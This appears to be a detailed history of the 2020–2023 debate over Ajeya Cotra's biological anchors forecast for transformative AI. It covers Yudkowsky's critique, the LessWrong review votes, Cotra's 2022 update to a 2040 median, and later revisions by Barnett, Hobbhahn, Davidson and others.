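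Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that methods keep improving even if the number of researchers stays constant, because their work determines how fast methods improve and the improvements add up. Shulman answered that experiments could separate the effects of methods and hardware, for example by running old programs on new machines, and that hardware usually contributed more. Kosoy asked whether, in that case, the classic search method of chess programs could match AlphaGo with some reasonable amount of extra computation, or whether a 1960s chatbot like Eliza could ever compete with GPT-3.

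Mark Xu replied that every method has a range in which more computation helps, beyond which the gains shrink. Within the old method's range, a new method may reduce the computation needed only about tenfold. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with more computation than the old one could use. Xu therefore credited most of the later improvement to hardware, even though the new method had "unlocked" it. This division of credit is partly arbitrary, since neither would have been enough alone. The forecast depends more on whether a suitable method reliably appears once the hardware exists, as Xu's model assumes.

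Using chess tests by a researcher named Hippke, Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. He chose Stockfish 8 over newer versions with neural networks because he wanted to exclude computation used during development. A team with the modern software could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computation than the winner, and a team with the old software on modern hardware could have won while spending far more than 1,000 times less.

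If the target is instead the best chess play of 2015, software matters much more than hardware, because old programs improve so slowly with extra computation that almost no amount would have brought them to that level. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, added that modern Stockfish beats older programs on equal hardware, even on old computers, as long as they have enough memory to load it.

Both sides could use these results. The fiftyfold saving in compute took about twenty years, or one halving every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra assumed for most of her anchors. But that saving is in the compute needed to reach a level that the old program had already reached. The 2015 comparison is probably closer to the case of transformative AI, and it favours Yudkowsky. The chess results don't show how far the methods of 2020 were from their limit.

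### What a 2020 FLOP means

Kosoy also asked what it meant to state Cotra's requirements in terms of 2020 methods if those methods stopped improving before they reached transformative AI. In that case, there might be no amount of computation with 2020 methods that would match a better method used in 2040. Kokotajlo answered that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough. Kosoy replied that she had asked what the quantity meant, not how large it was.

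Xu suggested treating progress as an exchange rate between operations in different years. If one operation in some later year does the work of *N* operations in 2020, and *N* grows smoothly, a forecaster can convert between the two even when researchers switch methods. Kosoy saw no reason why *N* should keep growing smoothly through a switch. Xu admitted that the starting estimate was the hard part and might go wrong in the same way as a 1950 estimate in watts.

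Elsewhere in the thread, when Kokotajlo asked for a response to Yudkowsky's tests on past technology, Cotra defined the computation requirement for a task. In her definition, a good research team, about the size of AlphaGo's, receives an enormous sum of money in a given year and has two to five years to solve the task. It can buy as much computation and data as it likes at that year's prices. The requirement is the amount of computation the team would buy under the cheapest plan that works. Cotra had spent about ten hours on the definition and still found it convoluted.

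This makes the quantity meaningful, and it weakens Yudkowsky's tests, because he held the methods fixed while Cotra allowed for new ones. A team that started in 2017 with a few years to work might have invented much of what went into GPT-2. Cotra thought such teams could have matched the GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with a lot more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios. But nobody can run the experiment, and her requirement includes a guess about what the team would discover, which Yudkowsky said nobody could predict.

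### Complaints about tone

Aryeh Englander wrote in a comment, which had 95 points, that the critique's condescension made it hard to read and its ideas hard to take seriously. He later explained that he thought it very unlikely that so many careful people were making such stupid mistakes, and more likely that Yudkowsky was misrepresenting them, in which case he had less reason to trust the rest of the critique. Englander didn't endorse this reasoning, but said it had affected how he read the critique.

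Kaj Sotala thought the critique relied heavily on Humbali, a deliberately stupid character, and that its conclusion would look weaker without him. Barnett enjoyed the writing but felt he was watching someone defeat a foolish version of people he agreed with. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, thought the critique made good arguments but was rude in places. Because Yudkowsky wrote OpenPhil's lines as well as his own, readers who hadn't studied Cotra's report couldn't easily tell which weaknesses in those lines were also in the report. Karnofsky's long quotations were partly a response to this problem.

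Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, defended Yudkowsky's tone. He thought Yudkowsky was trying to teach a way of thinking that no short explanation had ever conveyed, and that the condescension helped readers work out how he reached his answers. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested that readers might dislike conflict, sympathize with the people under attack, or resent someone who claimed too high a status. These reasons may explain some of the discomfort, but they don't address Sotala's complaint, which was about the argument. The site's team recommended a plain summary by another member, Grant Demaree, for readers short of time.

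### Scott Alexander's assessment

In February 2022 Alexander reviewed the dispute on Astral Codex Ten. He first changed Cotra's inputs. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight and the genome anchor less, cut the cap on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in hardware prices, and faster algorithmic progress. These changes moved the median forecast only from 2052 to about 2065.

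This stability made him nervous. Most of the inputs were guesses, and the estimates of the training requirement covered seventeen orders of magnitude, yet four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. A survey of 352 AI experts had given 2062, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus had given 2052. Either the methods agreed because they were accurate, or people were adjusting them until they got a date that sounded reasonable. To show how easily people can do the latter, he invented a Victorian scientist who thinks a ship must be as big as the Moon to travel through space as the Moon does. The scientist predicts the date of space travel from the growth of ocean liners and, with a little fudging, gets exactly 2052.

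Alexander split Platt's law into two weaker claims. The first is that the average predicted date moves forward by about a year every year. He thought this was roughly true between 1960 and the present, but not obviously true after 1980. The second is that predictions average about thirty years ahead. Barnett's trimmed data gave 25 years and Cotra had said 32, and Alexander couldn't decide whether that difference was enough to clear her of following the pattern. He didn't think the existence of an average was damning, since any set of predictions must have one.

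Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's arguments most persuasive: that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all, and that AI advances more through unpredictable changes of method than through steady improvement. But he thought both mainly made Cotra's date more uncertain. To show that the date was too late, Yudkowsky needed the next change of method to reduce the computing power AI requires. As Alexander understood it, Moravec had predicted AI too early, so Yudkowsky was predicting that Cotra would be wrong in the opposite direction.

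Two other things persuaded Alexander that the report was worth something. One was a table Christiano had made for it, comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts. The gaps varied by five orders of magnitude but were finite, which made the comparison with the brain feel "less mystical". The other was Shulman's model, which Alexander summarized as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear". If that is right, hardware progress roughly determines when the changes of method that Yudkowsky called unpredictable will arrive.

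Alexander then wrote that his update on the report was small, though not "literally zero". His view was already an average of Metaculus, the expert survey and a few people he trusted, and Cotra's date fell in the middle of it. He was more interested in whether to move towards Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky had given no distribution, only "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it", and Alexander left his view where it was. He wrote that he was already scared and couldn't see what an earlier date would change, since funders would gladly pay for any promising research, whether it needed five years or thirty.

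## How the forum voted on the two texts, 2022 and 2023

LessWrong's members voted on the report before Alexander published his assessment. The vote on 2020 posts closed on 25 January 2022, more than a month after Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky, so voters had time to read the report, the critique and the reply, though nobody recorded how many did.

### The vote on the report

The 211 voters cast 2,877 votes, about fourteen each, and the results came out on 2 February. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* reported that members with at least 1,000 karma ranked the report first, though three other posts had similar scores. Alignment Forum members put it well ahead of everything else. Among all voters, microCOVID.org, a website that estimates the risk of catching Covid from everyday activities, won by a wide margin. One of the organisers tried giving high-karma members three times the weight of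 other voters, but microCOVID.org still won easily, with the report second.

High-karma members and voters as a whole chose different winners, but their top tens had nine posts in common. One commenter thought it natural that high-karma members would favour technical AI posts more than the wider membership did. The report did well among voters generally and best among those who worked on its subject.

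Several people asked whether a useful website like microCOVID counted as intellectual progress. An organiser answered that the white paper behind it did, and that its method of breaking risk into units that can be added together would be useful well beyond Covid. A similar question applies to the biological anchors report, because people could value it as a calculator without believing the date it gave.

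When the organisers awarded the prizes, they quoted at length from Kokotajlo's review of *Draft report on AI timelines*. He praised the report above everything else on the subject but rejected its central numbers. He compared Cotra's framework to the models that climate scientists use. He thought other ways of forecasting AI were more like extending a graph of past temperatures, listing things that might push the temperature up or down, or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials.

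He thought the framework assumed less than readers believed. He argued that someone who expects data to limit AI more than computation does could still use it by entering a very high training requirement for 2020 and replacing Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with their own forecast of how fast data collection will improve. He thought everyone's timeline should come from some version of Cotra's model, and he objected to averaging the report's date with one from another method, such as extending the growth of the world economy. He would also have changed the event the model dated from transformative AI to the point after which people can do little to reduce the risks.

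A framework this flexible is hard to refute, and praise for it is not evidence for a forecast of 2050. Kokotajlo, for example, defended the framework in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* but agreed that the model's median was too late. He was arguing with Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher who was defending Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo thought people needed some distribution, for instance to advise a student on whether to go to graduate school, and he knew of no better framework for producing one. He said that when he used the model, he replaced the six anchors with his own distribution for the training requirement, and treated the anchors as only part of his evidence. Shimi replied that this didn't escape Yudkowsky's objection, because nobody had the information needed to fill in that distribution, whether or not they used biology.

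So the report's most favorable reviewer mainly valued it for its calculations. Other readers may have used it differently. One commenter, replying to Shulman, accepted that people could build their own forecasts with Cotra's model but thought most would just look at the default median.

### The vote on the critique

LessWrong's moderators curated Yudkowsky's critique, and the moderator who wrote the notice called it the most thoroughly argued case they had seen against predicting when AI will arrive by analogy with biology. Members voted on it a year later in the review of posts from 2021, and the results came out in early 2023. They had nominated 452 posts, of which 149 reached the final round, and 238 people voted. The critique came 94th, though *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* lists it at 93 because it numbers the posts from zero.

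One written review was kinder. The reviewer found the critique frustrating, said that it "needlessly insults people" and complained that it mixed irrelevant details with the main ideas, but concluded that "its key points are right". The reviewer thought Yudkowsky had identified the main mistakes of almost everyone who tries to work out timelines: choosing between options without enough evidence to separate them, piling up arbitrary assumptions until the result carries no information, and comparing biology with engineering without noticing that the two arrive at their designs in different ways. Like Kokotajlo in the previous year's vote, the reviewer was judging a way of forecasting more than a date.

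Voters put two of Yudkowsky's other pieces in the top ten, so they did not object to him as an author. His essay *Your Cheerful Price*, about finding the price at which you would be glad to do someone a favour, came third. A long conversation between him and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, about how hard it will be to make AI safe, came tenth.

Voters didn't mark people down for expecting AI soon, either. Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* came eighth, and his *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next few years of AI, came ninth. His *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which defended the kind of comparison with the brain that Yudkowsky attacked, came 74th, only twenty places above the critique.

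Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky wasn't on the list, so it had failed to get either enough nominations or a review. The same voters gave fifth place to his essay *This Can't Go On*, on why economic growth can't continue at its recent rate for long.

The reviews of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* help explain why a speculative post did so well. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* quotes the blogger nostalgebraist, who thought the post's great merit was that it reversed the usual question. Forecasters normally imagine an AI system and ask how much computation it would need, whereas Kokotajlo fixed the amount of computation and asked what people could build with it. This makes it easier to notice a better use for the same resources. Nostalgebraist said the approach had influenced his own view of Cotra's report.

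He was much less impressed by the five imaginary projects and, like an earlier commenter, complained that they didn't show what the extra computation would achieve. He worked out a small version of one of them, Amp(GPT-7), that would have needed no more computation than training GPT-3. It would run about 1,600 organisations of language models for 10,000 steps each, over about 1,600 rounds of selection. Nobody had bothered to run it, and he asked why 50,000 rounds should be enough if 1,600 were not. Kokotajlo's post didn't answer this question and still finished eighth, so its high place, like the report's, didn't mean that readers accepted the numbers.

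### Why the critique ranked so much lower

The forum voted on the two texts in different years, against different posts, and probably with some different voters. Ranks in the middle of the list also exaggerate small differences in score. In the weighted scores used for *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, two posts stood out, six or seven more formed a group below them, and after that the scores fell smoothly. A few more votes might have moved the critique up many places, though probably not into the top ten.

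Length alone can't explain why the critique came 94th. The report is far longer, although voters could read Cotra's post in a minute and rely on other people's summaries of the 169 pages behind it. The post that came fourth in the 2021 vote was also a short introduction to a long technical report, from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation. Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo is a better comparison because it had no short version to vote on. An organiser called it "fairly hard to read", without easily digestible conclusions, but still gave it a $600 prize for starting some of the most important discussions in the field.

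In February 2022 the organisers planned to print Cotra's report in their collection of the best posts of 2020, together with Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply. The published book, *The Carving of Reality*, has Alexander's Astral Codex Ten article instead. A note on the LessWrong copy of the article describes it as a shorter replacement for both the report and the critique. The book therefore leaves out Cotra's text, which won the vote, but still presents Yudkowsky's argument, even though his critique finished 94th.

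Tone is harder to rule out. Even the favourable reviewer complained about the insults, and Englander's comment had shown that many readers felt the same. Ngo could speak for himself in the conversation that came tenth, whereas Yudkowsky wrote all of OpenPhil's lines in the critique. But four other real conversations involving Yudkowsky came 49th, 58th, 100th and 107th, so the critique was about as popular as most of his dialogues that year, and the tenth-placed one was the exception. Voters may have picked one of them to stand for the whole series.

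The results page shows the exact strength of each vote, but not whether a negative vote was a complaint about the tone or about the argument.

The written reviews best fit the idea that voters rewarded posts they could use. Both winners of the 2020 vote were calculators that accept a user's own numbers. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* gave forecasters a new question to ask. Yudkowsky told readers to stop doing this sort of calculation and offered no median to replace it, so even a reader who fully agreed with him could be left with nothing new to work with. But only a few voters wrote reviews, and the rest may have had other reasons.

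Posts arguing about someone else's text, such as the critique, also did badly, a pattern unrelated to usefulness. Karnofsky's reply missed the final, and a detailed review by Shimi and two colleagues of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* came 144th. Voters looking for lasting contributions might reasonably give most of the credit to the text that started a discussion. Three posts are too few to establish this, but it would explain why the critique and Karnofsky's reply did so much worse than Cotra's report.

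Who voted could also matter. Habryka, reviewing one of Yudkowsky's conversations, wrote that many people's jobs and funding relied on Yudkowsky's arguments being false. He thought this made the field of AI alignment unable to take them seriously, and he regretted not having engaged with them more closely himself. Those arguments were that AI alignment is extremely difficult, which might imply that much of the existing research is useless. An earlier date for AGI doesn't imply this, and if anything it makes the research more urgent. The 2020 results also give some reason to doubt that different voters would have changed much, since high-karma members and the whole site chose nearly the same top ten.

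### Karma before and after

Karma scores show a different pattern from the Annual Review results. The page for Cotra's post lists later posts that link to it, with their scores. Copies of the page survive from May 2024, March 2025 and August 2026.

| Post | May 2024 | March 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's two-year update (August 2022) | 288 | 293 | 294 |
| Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky (December 2021) | 150 | 149 | 155 |
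| LessWrong copy of Alexander's article (August 2023) | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| EA Forum copy of the report (December 2020) | 35 | 35 | 35 |

In August 2026, Karnofsky's introduction to the "Most Important Century" series had 70 karma, and his reply had more than twice as much. But the introduction reached the final of the 2021 vote, where it placed 124th, and the reply did not. Readers evidently liked the reply when it came out, but a year later too few of them thought it worth preserving.

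The scores barely moved between 2024 and 2026, although AI improved a great deal in that time. Karnofsky's reply gained five points and Cotra's update gained six, and one strong upvote from a member with 1,000 karma is worth six. Old posts can still gain karma if people keep reading them. A July 2023 post about when AGI might arrive, which also links to the report, rose from 95 to 140 over the same period. People who changed their minds about Cotra or Yudkowsky don't seem to have changed their votes, so karma doesn't show how opinion shifted.

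The comments are more informative. Under the LessWrong copy of Alexander's article, a reader wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 allowed people to reject almost everything in the report, and that Yudkowsky "happens to be correct". The same reader called the analysis garbage but added that nobody could have known this until late 2022, when models began to show signs of generality. By this account, the people who voted for the report in January 2022 could not have known its analysis was bad. Those who ranked the critique a year later had seen ChatGPT, though not GPT-4.

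### Whose dates people trusted

Neither vote measured when members expected transformative AI. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum answered a survey that came closer, about whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most.

The two most common answers, Cotra and the respondents' own judgment, each came up at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky formed a middle group, each appearing roughly twice as often as any of the remaining names. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the same groups. Yudkowsky did about as well as two of the people who had publicly disagreed with him, even though he had never given a median for anyone to adopt, so his low place in the 2021 vote, held a few months later, doesn't mean people ignored him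 on this subject.

The sample was small and anyone could take part, so it may not represent forum users, let alone funders. One commenter suspected that respondents overstated how independently they had formed their views, because having your own view is more respectable than borrowing one. Another pointed out that Epoch AI, when comparing forecasts, had trusted Cotra less than the respondents did and had given more weight to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record.

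The survey also asked about people, whose views can change. In August 2022, two months before the survey, Cotra had moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, so respondents who deferred to her latest view were no longer deferring to the date in her report.

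## Revisions and criticisms of the model, 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 Cotra said she had moved her median from 2050 to 2040 because of many gradual changes over two years. During that time, very early dates had become much more common on LessWrong and among some machine-learning researchers. Other people were also changing her model, and they got dates both earlier and later than hers.

### Cotra's new probabilities

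Cotra recalled that the report had given a median of about 2050 for transformative AI and about a 15% chance by 2036, slightly below the 18% and 20% quoted elsewhere. Both estimates were close to her own view at the time. Her new estimates were a 10% chance by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Cotra's probabilities for early dates changed most. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which tripled the odds. By her reckoning, this meant that what she had learned since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her probability for 2050 rose only from about 50% to 60%. The distribution also narrowed. The dates by which she gave transformative AI a 10% and a 60% chance of arriving had been 32 years apart, at 2032 and 2064, and were now 24 years apart.

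Some readers found the shape of Cotra's 2022 forecast odd. It put 10% on the years up to 2026, only 5% on the next four and 20% on the six after that. Cotra agreed that the figure for 2026 seemed a bit high and was tempted to move the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028. Another reader noticed that the yearly probability fell from almost 4% just before 2040 to 1% just after. Cotra explained that training budgets were still low enough in 2022 to grow very quickly, but that by the 2040s or 2050s developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars and would struggle to keep increasing that amount. The reader accepted this but doubted that anyone could be sure the slowdown would come right around 2040.

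### What changed her mind

Cotra's most important reason was that she had lowered her estimate of what a model must be able to do to be transformative. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research, because the resulting AI could help build the AI that automates everything else. For example, if producing an AI scientist would take ten more years of human work, AI that made the research ten times faster would reduce that to one year. Cotra hadn't changed her definition of "transformative", but her 2050 and 2040 medians are for models with somewhat different abilities.

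The lower bar also changed two inputs. A model that automates one field can be smaller than one that automates them all, and it may need less experience before it can tell whether it is improving. In the report, the main argument for long horizons was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. Cotra had seen little evidence since then that developers could train this ability cheaply. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples, but so could a person, almost at once. A program called EfficientZero still took a couple of hours per game to learn facts such as which way a paddle moves, and she thought a person would need 15 to 60 seconds. (A commenter objected that an adult has already spent years watching things move.)

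She decided instead that the first transformative models might not need this ability. Models have a great deal of code to learn from, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it. Models trained on short tasks might therefore speed up AI research enormously while still being slow to learn anything unfamiliar.

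This led Cotra to add an anchor for a language model enlarged to roughly the size of a brain. Her old short-horizon anchor covered horizons from one to about 1,000 seconds, with an average of about 32. A language model's horizon is about one second, so the new anchor's estimate of the computation needed is roughly a thirtieth of the old one's. Kokotajlo had pressed her on this possibility in 2020.

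She also reconsidered the report's trend lines, which extended past rates of progress in chips and algorithms without accounting for their causes. If AI products made money, companies would invest more in research, and AI might do part of that research. Both would make progress faster than the old trends implied.

Her remaining reasons were smaller:

- Deep learning had kept improving with scale. Cotra had expected this, but it could have stopped, so her confidence rose modestly.
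- AI had passed some benchmarks notably sooner than forecasters predicted. She wasn't sure how much this should count.
- The report had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

The correction for hardware prices has a limited effect on the date. Under the report's assumptions, cheaper chips, larger budgets and better methods together doubled the effective computation in the largest training run about every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years.

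### Reasons for a later date

Cotra had much weaker reasons to move the date later. She was surprised that companies had not done more with language models, for instance by selling assistants that wrote emails and did simple shopping. This might have meant that the models were less impressive than they looked, or that useful products were harder to build than she had thought. A commenter suggested instead that large companies feared bad publicity if a model said something harmful.

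Another reason was the 2022 Chinchilla result, in which Hoffmann and colleagues found that training is most efficient when the amount of data grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters. The report's formula had data growing with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. One commenter put the best ratio at about 30 word fragments per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 9 × 10¹⁵ samples, about fourteen times as many as the report's formula gives.

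Other commenters found it strange that a more efficient way to train models should delay AI, since developers could always keep using the old way. Whether Chinchilla implies a delay depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If transformative AI must have a certain number of parameters, Chinchilla implies that training it properly takes more data, but if it must reach a certain level of performance, a smaller model can do so with less compute. Cotra had fixed the number of parameters because she started from the brain. One critic thought this estimate much too uncertain to outweigh the obvious lesson that developers could now scale up more efficiently.

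That criticism resembles Yudkowsky's, but most of Cotra's own reasons do not. She credited Shulman, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Davidson with prompting or helping to develop them, and she kept the comparison with the brain that Yudkowsky had told her to abandon in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. She still rejected the idea that AI would suddenly become much more general when someone stumbled on "a deep core of intelligence". Her new treatment of research comes closest to Yudkowsky's critique, because it corrects her graphs much as he had wanted Kurzweil to correct his own.

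She acknowledged that social pressure could have biased her in either direction. A large revision might make people think less of her earlier judgment, which gave her reason to suspect that she had moved too little. On the other hand, most of her friends expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. She thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have called them too early, and admitted that she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been.

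The new dates did not greatly change her plans. In theory they justified moving money from other causes to AI safety, but the work of finding and judging grants limited that spending. She expected mainly to be more forceful about urgency when recruiting.

### Would chips keep getting cheaper?

Six months before Cotra's update, Matthew Barnett had argued for later dates in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). He called Cotra's report the most useful he had seen, but said it should not make anyone much more certain about when AI would arrive. He still thought, as he had before 2020, that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away.

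His main complaint was that Cotra used a wide distribution for the training requirement but single numbers for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. The final curve therefore left out any uncertainty about those three. If AI needs ten more halvings in cost and each takes two years, the wait is 20 years. If the halving time is equally likely to be one, two or three years, the wait is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30 years. The median is the same, but the early and late dates become much more likely.

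Barnett also thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic. Cotra had assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years for fifty years, while one estimate for the previous decade was three and a half years. Over the full period, computation would become about a million times cheaper at her rate but only about 20,000 times cheaper at the slower one. She had given some weight to a technical adviser's remark that Nvidia's newest chip was much better than the one it replaced, which Barnett considered a particularly weak argument. He gave only a 20% chance that the trend would speed up within twenty years and keep that pace for another thirty.

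One commenter, who worked in a field close to chip manufacturing, added a reason to expect a slowdown. The cost of an advanced chip factory had been doubling about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. A factory that opened in Taiwan in 2020 cost $17 billion, and if both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's yearly output by about 2080. Someone replied that each factory also produces far more than its predecessors, so the cost per chip had stayed fairly steady, and that companies could build smaller factories if they had to. The first commenter doubted that smaller factories would work well, because the machines that print the finest circuits cost about €150 million each and make their light by vaporizing droplets of tin with a laser, which produces no usable light if the laser is weaker.

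Other readers thought Barnett's evidence could support earlier dates. One pointed out that adding uncertainty to Cotra's curve raises the probability of AI by 2030 as well as the probability of it arriving much later. This reader also suspected that the price of computation for AI was falling faster than the price of computation in general, because of specialised chips, better connections between them and lower-precision arithmetic.

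Later measurements gave some support to this. *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the computation a dollar buys on graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, doubled about every 2.5 years, as Cotra had assumed. For the processors that machine-learning researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.07 years. These figures weaken Barnett's claim about the recent past, but they don't show whether the trend will last for fifty years, which was the larger part of his objection.

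Barnett also publicly disputed Karnofsky's claim that the biological anchors analysis pointed to transformative AI this century however one ran it. Barnett called the claim misleading because it depended on decades of fast progress and was only barely true with the report's conservative inputs. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky accepted that his wording had been unclear. He had meant that the report tried many approaches, not that every plausible version gave a date this century. He also thought it wrong to slow the hardware forecast without changing anything else. Barnett agreed but questioned whether algorithms would improve faster to compensate, since researchers would have more reason to look for better methods but less new hardware to test them on.

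### How much depends on Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist made a broader version of this criticism in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought Cotra's elaborate model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the trend of chips doubling in power about every two years, would continue. If it continues for long enough, somebody can afford any amount of computation, even enough to simulate the whole of evolution.

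Alexander wrote that he never entirely understood the objection. He agreed that the forecast assumed chips would keep improving until there was enough computation, but said it also assumed that no meteor would hit the Earth, and that the model was still useful for calculating a date given such assumptions. The comparison is a little unfair to nostalgebraist, because a meteor strike was very unlikely, while Barnett had already given reasons to think that progress in chips was slowing.

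By Cotra's own numbers, nostalgebraist was largely right. If computing prices stayed at their 2020 level, a budget of $800 billion in 2050 would buy 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of about 3 × 10³². That is just under the short-horizon median after thirty years of algorithmic progress, 10²⁹ FLOP, but almost 400 times too little for the medium-horizon one. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 would fall well below even odds, though not to zero. His description is almost exact for the evolution anchor, which needs 10³⁶ FLOP even after all the algorithmic progress Cotra allowed. At 2020 prices, that would cost more than 100,000 times the world's yearly output.

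He also warned readers, almost in passing, not to trust the forecast of algorithmic progress. He complained that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things", but he did not blame her for admitting how little time she had given the forecast.

A commenter on Cotra's update thought politics might matter more than any of these trends. The commenter argued that if computation limits AI, governments could easily slow it down, because advanced chips come from a few factories that cost billions and are impossible to hide. If regulation then delayed AI by twenty years, every forecast that had set regulation aside would look bad, however carefully its author had stated that condition. Another reader expected the public to react too late for regulation to cause such a delay.

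### Finding a design that works

Jennifer Lin, who won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, asked whether enough computation would produce transformative AI at all. She gave reasons to doubt that the network designs of 2022 would reach human-level intelligence by being made larger. If they don't, researchers will have to search for a better design. She pointed out that nobody knows how to define a set of designs that contains one that works and is small or orderly enough to search efficiently.

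This matters most for the evolution anchor, which Karnofsky had treated as a fallback. A computer can search only the designs its programmers have given it a way to describe. Evolution worked with genes and cells, and we know that at least one arrangement of those can think. Nobody has shown that any set of artificial networks a programmer could write down includes one that can think, so a researcher could use all 10⁴¹ FLOP searching a set that contains none.

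On its own, this barely changes the report's median, which hardly depends on the evolution anchor. Lin's doubts about existing designs could affect the forecast more. The three neural-network anchors had 65% of the weight, and all three fail if larger versions of familiar networks stop improving too early. Someone persuaded by Lin would put the chance that none of the anchors is enough above Cotra's 10%, and might put the chance of transformative AI this century below 50%.

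### Faster algorithms and smaller models

Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed the inputs in the opposite direction. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he said he had listed all his disagreements before recalculating the date. His best guesses gave 2036 as the median year in which someone could afford to train transformative AI. He thought it might take up to four more years for the model to be built and change the economy.

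| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's computation compared with a brain's | 10 times | about a third | a tenth |
| Weight on evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Weight on genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
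| 10% chance by | about 2032 | about 2025 | before 2025 |
| Median | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |
| 75% chance by | about 2085 | about 2052 | about 2038 |

Hobbhahn assumed a much smaller model than Cotra did. She had guessed that human engineers would do worse than nature. He thought that brains were bigger than they needed to be, because a person sees little data and can't learn from many lives in parallel, as copies of a model can. His model does about one-thirtieth as much computation as hers, which cuts the training requirement about 500-fold by the report's formula.

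He also thought algorithms were improving much faster than Cotra had assumed. Progress seemed faster for transformers, the networks behind language models, than for the image-recognition models she had relied on. Her estimate also left out the large industry that writes software to make AI chips run more efficiently, and AI's own contributions, such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

Like Barnett, Hobbhahn objected to the use of single values for prices and algorithmic progress, which he said made the model overconfident. When he allowed for that uncertainty in his personal forecast, along with wars, pandemics and other disruptions, his median moved later, from 2036 to 2041. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten suggested that using distributions for these inputs might also have helped Cotra formally test how much her result depended on them.

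Only one of Hobbhahn's main disagreements pointed to a later date, and he soon withdrew it. He had expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra did, but in December 2023 he wrote that he had been looking at the wrong kind of arithmetic. AI developers had moved to less precise calculations on specialised parts of the chip, and hardware performance on those calculations was improving faster than Moore's law. By then he thought even his aggressive forecast was too cautious, and his median was 2030 or earlier. He added that Kokotajlo had consistently shown better intuitions about timelines than anyone else he knew of.

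### AI that speeds up AI research

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a revised model in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. He had already helped Cotra think about how investment affects progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main addition was a term for AI improving itself, and it moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

In the kind of model that Cotra had called for, the rate of progress depends on the amount of research. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more research on chips and algorithms, and it also does some of that research itself. Progress speeds up, the next AI is better still, and the cycle repeats. This makes the forecast date earlier even if the computation needed with 2020 methods stays the same.

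Davidson's ten-year shift is the same size as Cotra's, but the two are not independent evidence, because she had drawn on his research for her update and he started from her report.

The slowest part of the cycle limits how fast the whole cycle can go. A commenter on Cotra's update doubted that a shortage of researchers was what held AI back. Most of the surprising benchmark progress she had mentioned came from two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, and developers had combined fairly simple techniques with a huge amount of computation on both. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. Another commenter accepted that AI could find many small improvements to networks by trial and error, but saw no evidence that these would add up to a system that could automate the rest of science. Cotra expected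 coding models to take over more and more complex parts of a researcher's work, perhaps quite quickly, without any single decisive moment.

Even without this feedback, Cotra's original equations could give very different dates depending on the inputs. Hadshar used the median answers of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, from a forecasting tournament and got a median of about 2090, more than fifty years later than Hobbhahn's. This date was later than Cotra's mostly because the superforecasters expected the price of computation to fall more slowly and spending to grow more slowly. With the most conservative of their plausible inputs, transformative AI by 2100 was less likely than not.

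The superforecasters had answered questions about individual inputs and had not endorsed the model, so 2090 was not their own forecast for transformative AI. By 2023, estimates of actual prices and training costs suggested that a few of their short-range predictions had already failed, even though they had made those predictions after Cotra made hers.

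## The report's inputs compared with data up to 2026

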